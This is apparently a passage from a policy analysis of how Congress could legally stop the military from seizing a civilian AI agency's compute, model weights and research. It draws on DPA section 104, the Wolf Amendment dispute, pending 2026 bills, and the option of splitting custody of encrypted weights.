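Under section 104(b) of the act, 50 U.S.C. 4514(b), the government may not use Title I "to require action or compliance by any private person to assist in any way" with producing chemical or biological weapons, or with any "other involvement in chemical or biological warfare capabilities" (FindLaw, *Limitation on actions without congressional authorization*). If the private laboratory had a model that predicts how molecules affect the body, the Pentagon could not use a rated order to make the laboratory design a nerve agent with it.

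But the ban doesn't cover work "authorized by the President" or by a designee at the top level of the federal pay scale, which consists mostly of cabinet secretaries. The designee can't delegate the decision further. Section 104(b) therefore stops a general or a purchasing officer from acting alone, but it doesn't stop a president from authorizing the work.

Section 104(a) gives companies firmer protection against price controls than they have against compelled work on chemical weapons. It bars wage and price controls under the act without "prior authorization of such action by a joint resolution of Congress," as quoted in LegalFix's *Limitation on actions without congressional authorization*. This rule and the one on chemical weapons both date from October 1992, according to the source note in CustomsMobile's *Limitation on actions without congressional authorization*.

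The Congressional Research Service lists section 104 among the few parts of the DPA that do not expire. But the limit on weapons work in section 104(b) covers only orders under Title I. If Title I lapsed and the government placed an order under the Selective Service Act instead, that limit would not apply.

### A model clause

Congress could give the example charter a broader limit by adding a fifth clause:

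> No one may use the Defense Production Act, the Selective Service Act, section 4882 of title 10, section 706 of the Communications Act, IEEPA, the Export Control Reform Act or the Invention Secrecy Act to take, delay or restrict compute, models or research that the agency owns or has under contract. The government may obtain those resources for military use only under this clause. Congress may authorize military use by a joint resolution that cites this clause. The authorization ends after 60 days unless Congress renews it in the same way. When it ends, the military must return the resources and delete its copies. The president must notify Congress, the director and every affected supplier and user at least 72 hours before the use begins. Suppliers, research partners and users with reserved compute may sue in federal court to enforce this clause. The department that receives the resources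 must pay for the resulting losses from its own budget.

Only a charter clause enacted by statute can limit these powers. A nonprofit's articles of incorporation or a grant agreement can't exempt anyone from federal law, and a president could revoke an executive order containing the same clause.

Part (a), which covers the named statutes, would keep a rated order from diverting the agency's chips. Clauses 1 and 3 don't prevent this because they bind only the agency. In the chip example, the cloud company would still have to rent its 40,000 available chips to the Pentagon, but it could not take the other 30,000 from the agency. Part (a) would also block the seizure powers and secrecy orders on the agency's research.

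Any such list will be incomplete, and this one omits 28 U.S.C. 1498, so a weapons manufacturer could still use the laboratory's patents on government work. It also omits the supply-chain laws, ordinary classification and the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would be unlikely to let any program publish bomb designs, but it could limit classification of the agency's other work. Part (a) also does not stop the cloud company from choosing to break its contract if the Pentagon pays more.

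The clause could lose votes because it covers IEEPA and export law. As written, it would let scientists working for a sanctioned government join the project and take the model weights back to their country. A version that protected only partners from listed allied countries would have a better chance of passing.

**Exclusive means.** Part (b) counters the argument that a general law, such as an authorization to use military force, implicitly allows the president to take the models. Under part (b), an order to take them would fall in Jackson's third category. But similar words in the 1978 surveillance law failed to stop President Bush's surveillance program for about five years, so part (b) needs the notice and the right to sue. Part (b) also can't settle a claim that the Constitution gives the president the power directly.

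**Congress controls the trigger.** Part (c) is modeled on section 104(a) of the DPA and section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act. None of the dozens of existing emergencies would activate it. The president would need a majority in both houses to begin, whereas today Congress usually needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency the president wants to keep. The weakness is that an attack could come when Congress can't meet.

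Secrecy orders and declared emergencies can continue for decades through routine renewals, so part (d) would set a time limit on the military's use unless Congress acted. The limit would work better for chips than for copied weights, because it is hard to verify that copies have been deleted.

**Notice.** Part (e) addresses the case of the hospital that doesn't know why its computing jobs are slow. As a precedent, the U.S. Code bars federal spending on deploying or storing chemical or biological weapons abroad without "prior notice" to Congress and the host country. The agency's users need notice too, because members of Congress who received a classified notice could not pass it on. Seventy-two hours would be enough time to ask a judge for a temporary order, but a president who ignored the clause could copy the weights in less than an hour.

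**The right to sue.** Part (f) gives the people it names an express right to sue, which the border-wall plaintiffs probably lacked. Anyone suing under it would still need a concrete injury, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't create one just by giving people a right to sue. Part (f) therefore helps a hospital that lost chips more than one that objects only to the Pentagon having a copy of the weights.

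**Compensation.** The DPA shields the cloud company from the agency's claim for the lost chips, and part (g) makes the government pay instead. At $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 chips for 90 days (2,160 hours) would cost $129.6 million. The clause charges the department that took the chips because the Treasury normally pays court judgments from a permanent fund. As with contract damages, the payment would not return the chips to the agency.

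### The Wolf Amendment

Congress can also ban spending on an activity. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used a spending law to stop both from working with China. The executive branch rejected the ban, and a dispute followed.

The Wolf Amendment, which became law on April 15, 2011, barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using money provided by the same law for any program or contract to "coordinate bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless a later law specifically authorized the activity. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) reproduces the text.

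Three weeks later, the science office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister in Washington, and the office gave a dinner for Chinese officials. The office estimated that the week's events cost about $3,500, including the time of nine employees. Physics Today's *Holdren’s China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* (2011) reported Holdren's testimony that the Justice Department had advised him to go ahead.

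The department argued in a written opinion on September 19 that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to conduct diplomacy, including choosing who speaks for the country. It said Congress could not use its control of money to take over a power that it could not control directly. The department applied this reasoning to staff preparation, travel, meals and small gifts as well as the talks themselves.

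The opinion left part of the ban in effect. Congress could, for instance, refuse to pay for the office to attend a conference where American companies discussed how to meet energy targets, even if those targets came from an agreement with China.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded on October 11 that the science office had broken the law. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Armstrong (2011) told a House subcommittee that the office had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. The GAO left it to the courts to decide whether the ban was constitutional, and knew of no court that had considered the question.

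Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account," according to SpaceNews, but the department had advised Holdren to hold the meetings. No prosecution appears to have followed. Congress instead cut the budget of Holdren's office from $6.6 million to $4.5 million (Physics Today's *Appropriators cut OSTP budget by one-third, spare James Webb Space Telescope* (2011)). Congress also relaxed the ban so that the office could work with China on subjects such as public health and disaster response. By April 2012, Holdren had agreed to give 30 days' notice of bilateral meetings, and a spending bill for 2013 granted the office's full request of $5.85 million (Physics Today's *Congressman and White House science adviser settle rift over China policy* (2012)).

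NASA obeyed the same text. It suspended joint work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, canceled visits and stopped receiving satellite data from stations in China. The ban on NASA's work with China is still in force, and Ropes & Gray (2026) explain that grant applicants must promise to comply with it. A false promise can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The example agency could demand a similar promise from its cloud company and laboratory.

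Compliance has been uneven among the researchers NASA funds. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) identified papers that credited NASA funding and listed co-authors from Chinese institutions. Co-authorship doesn't prove a violation, but the committee also found that NASA did little to check compliance after awarding grants.

A spending ban in the example charter would put officials at personal risk, because knowingly and willfully violating the Antideficiency Act is a crime. The ban would have to cover every department's money, because if it covered only the agency's, the Pentagon could pay for access itself. The law on chemical weapons abroad avoids this gap by covering money from "this Act or any other Act."

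The Justice Department's argument is weaker against such a ban than it was against Wolf's, because designing a weapon in a civilian laboratory is not diplomacy. A president's lawyers could still try a similar argument based on the president's command of the armed forces.

### An absolute ban or an emergency exit

Clause 1 of the example charter is an absolute ban, while the model clause allows an exception through Congress. Supporters of an absolute ban can point to how broad exceptions become. For example, a 1969 law restricts chemical and biological weapons, but a section reproduced by Justia lets the president suspend any part of the law during any national emergency declared by Congress or the president. Dozens of emergencies are in force, so that condition is almost always met.

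An absolute ban is also a clearer promise to foreign scientists and gives judges a simpler question to decide. Congress can still pass an exception quickly when one is needed, as it did with the First War Powers Act after Pearl Harbor.

The argument for an exit is that a president under enough pressure will break an absolute ban. In the earlier example of a foreign attack on American power plants, the president would probably use the agency's model even if clause 3 banned it. An exit would at least give the president a lawful way to do so, with notice to Congress and an end date. The Wolf dispute gives this argument some support, since it ended only after Congress relaxed the ban and Holdren accepted a notice rule.

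In 2004, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers used after a terrorist attack should become harder to extend over time. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Later extensions would last two months each and require 60 percent of the vote, then 70, then 80 for every extension after that. Ackerman wanted to allow a fast response without letting emergency government become normal.

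Rising majorities would let a minority end a measure the country still needed. If the attack on the power plants lasted a year, 21 senators could stop the military from using the model to defend the plants. If the requirement were only in a statute, a simple majority could get around it by passing a new law that granted the same power, subject to the president's veto. Supporters would still have to act to keep the power, because it would lapse if they failed to find the votes.

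The best design may treat weights and compute differently. Congress could ban any transfer of the weights, because one copy would defeat every later safeguard. It could then allow a short exception for compute, perhaps seven days before Congress must vote, during which the agency's staff run the model on problems the military sends. The military would get the answer about the power plants without getting the model.

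### Bills on military AI

The 2026 bills on military AI mostly limit what the Pentagon may do with it. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17. It would ban autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization, AI spying on Americans, and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons (Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). The secretary of defense could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for a short period, and the bill was still in committee at the end of August (Modern Action). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar bill in June (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

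Some of these ideas appeared in the annual defense authorization bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, while urging the Pentagon to use more of them. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

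The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control on January 3, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defense spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Any bill not enacted before the new Congress convenes will have to start again.

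As described, none of these bills would stop the Pentagon from taking a civilian program's model. They would apply the same rules to it as to a model the Pentagon had bought.

### Bills on emergency powers

On August 20, 2026, Representatives Chip Roy, a Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Democrat, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act (Rep. Chip Roy's office's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would end a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress would also have to approve each power the president wanted to use and renew the emergency every year. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances during that term. The 30 days would not start while an attack or other emergency physically prevented Congress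 from meeting, which suggests a way to fill the gap in part (c) of the model clause.

Unlike Ackerman's plan, the bill requires only an ordinary majority each time. An emergency with steady support from 55 percent of each house could last indefinitely under the bill but would end within a few months under Ackerman's plan.

The bill would do little to protect the example agency. It excludes emergencies that use only IEEPA, so a president could still cut off the foreign scientists. The government can also issue rated orders and secrecy orders, and classify information, without an emergency. H.R. 7688, the DPA renewal bill, probably would not require one for a rated order to a single company.

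Two other House bills have stalled. The National Emergencies Reform Act, which would require congressional approval and end every emergency after five years, had not moved since June 2025 (Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025)). A simpler bill with a 30-day limit had not moved since January 2025 (Congress Docket's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025)). Earlier versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act and a companion bill passed a House committee by unanimous voice vote and a Senate committee by 13 to 1, according to the Niskanen Center, but neither became law.

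A bill from House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) deals with problems that the Wolf dispute exposed. It would let the head of the GAO sue over Antideficiency Act violations, though courts might question whether an officer who works for Congress can bring such suits. It would also require the Justice Department's opinions on budget law to be published and limit the president's wartime powers under the Communications Act.

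### Who holds the weights and the compute

All these clauses depend on someone obeying or enforcing them. Congress can also arrange the program so that no single official or company can hand it over.

Under the example charter, a valid order to the private laboratory would be enough to obtain the weights. If only the agency held them, a president could replace the director with someone who would release them. Giving the weights to a nonprofit would avoid that risk, but the powers over private companies would then apply to them.

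Congress could divide control instead. The agency could encrypt the stored weights and split the key with a nonprofit trustee and a university, so that any two of the three could unlock them. A president who controlled the agency would still need the trustee or the university to cooperate, or a legal order against one of them. A transfer that would have taken 27 minutes could then become a dispute lasting days or weeks, long enough for a judge to act. But the machines that run the model normally need the unlocked weights, so whoever controls those machines may be able to copy them. The program would have to protect the data center as carefully as the key.

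Similar choices apply to where the agency gets its compute. If the agency owned its chips, the Pentagon could not displace its work by placing a rated order with a cloud company, although the president could still direct the agency. Renting from several companies would limit the effect of any one rated order. If the agency rented 20,000 chips from each of three companies and lost one company's share, its 90-day training run would take 135 days, assuming the work scaled evenly, compared with 180 days in the earlier example. Training across separate data centers would also add some delay.

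The Pentagon would also have less reason to take civilian chips if it had enough of its own. It has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. But that money depends on a separate budget bill, which Congress had not passed by mid-November.

The agency could place some machines with a local company in an allied country. American seizure laws would be much harder to use against those machines, but the host government may have emergency powers of its own, and US export controls could still restrict what the agency sends there.

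Congress could also require a foreign partner's consent before any military use. A later Congress could cancel that rule inside the United States, as the Justice Department's 2011 opinion recognized for international agreements in general. The requirement would be harder to bypass if the partner held something the program needed, such as part of the key or a dataset stored abroad.

A foreign partner with a share in the model could refuse to let the Pentagon use it, but under IEEPA that share could also let a president freeze the model in a declared emergency. The partner's right to refuse should therefore come from an agreement between governments that gives it no ownership of the model, though a president might argue that even that right counts as a foreign interest.
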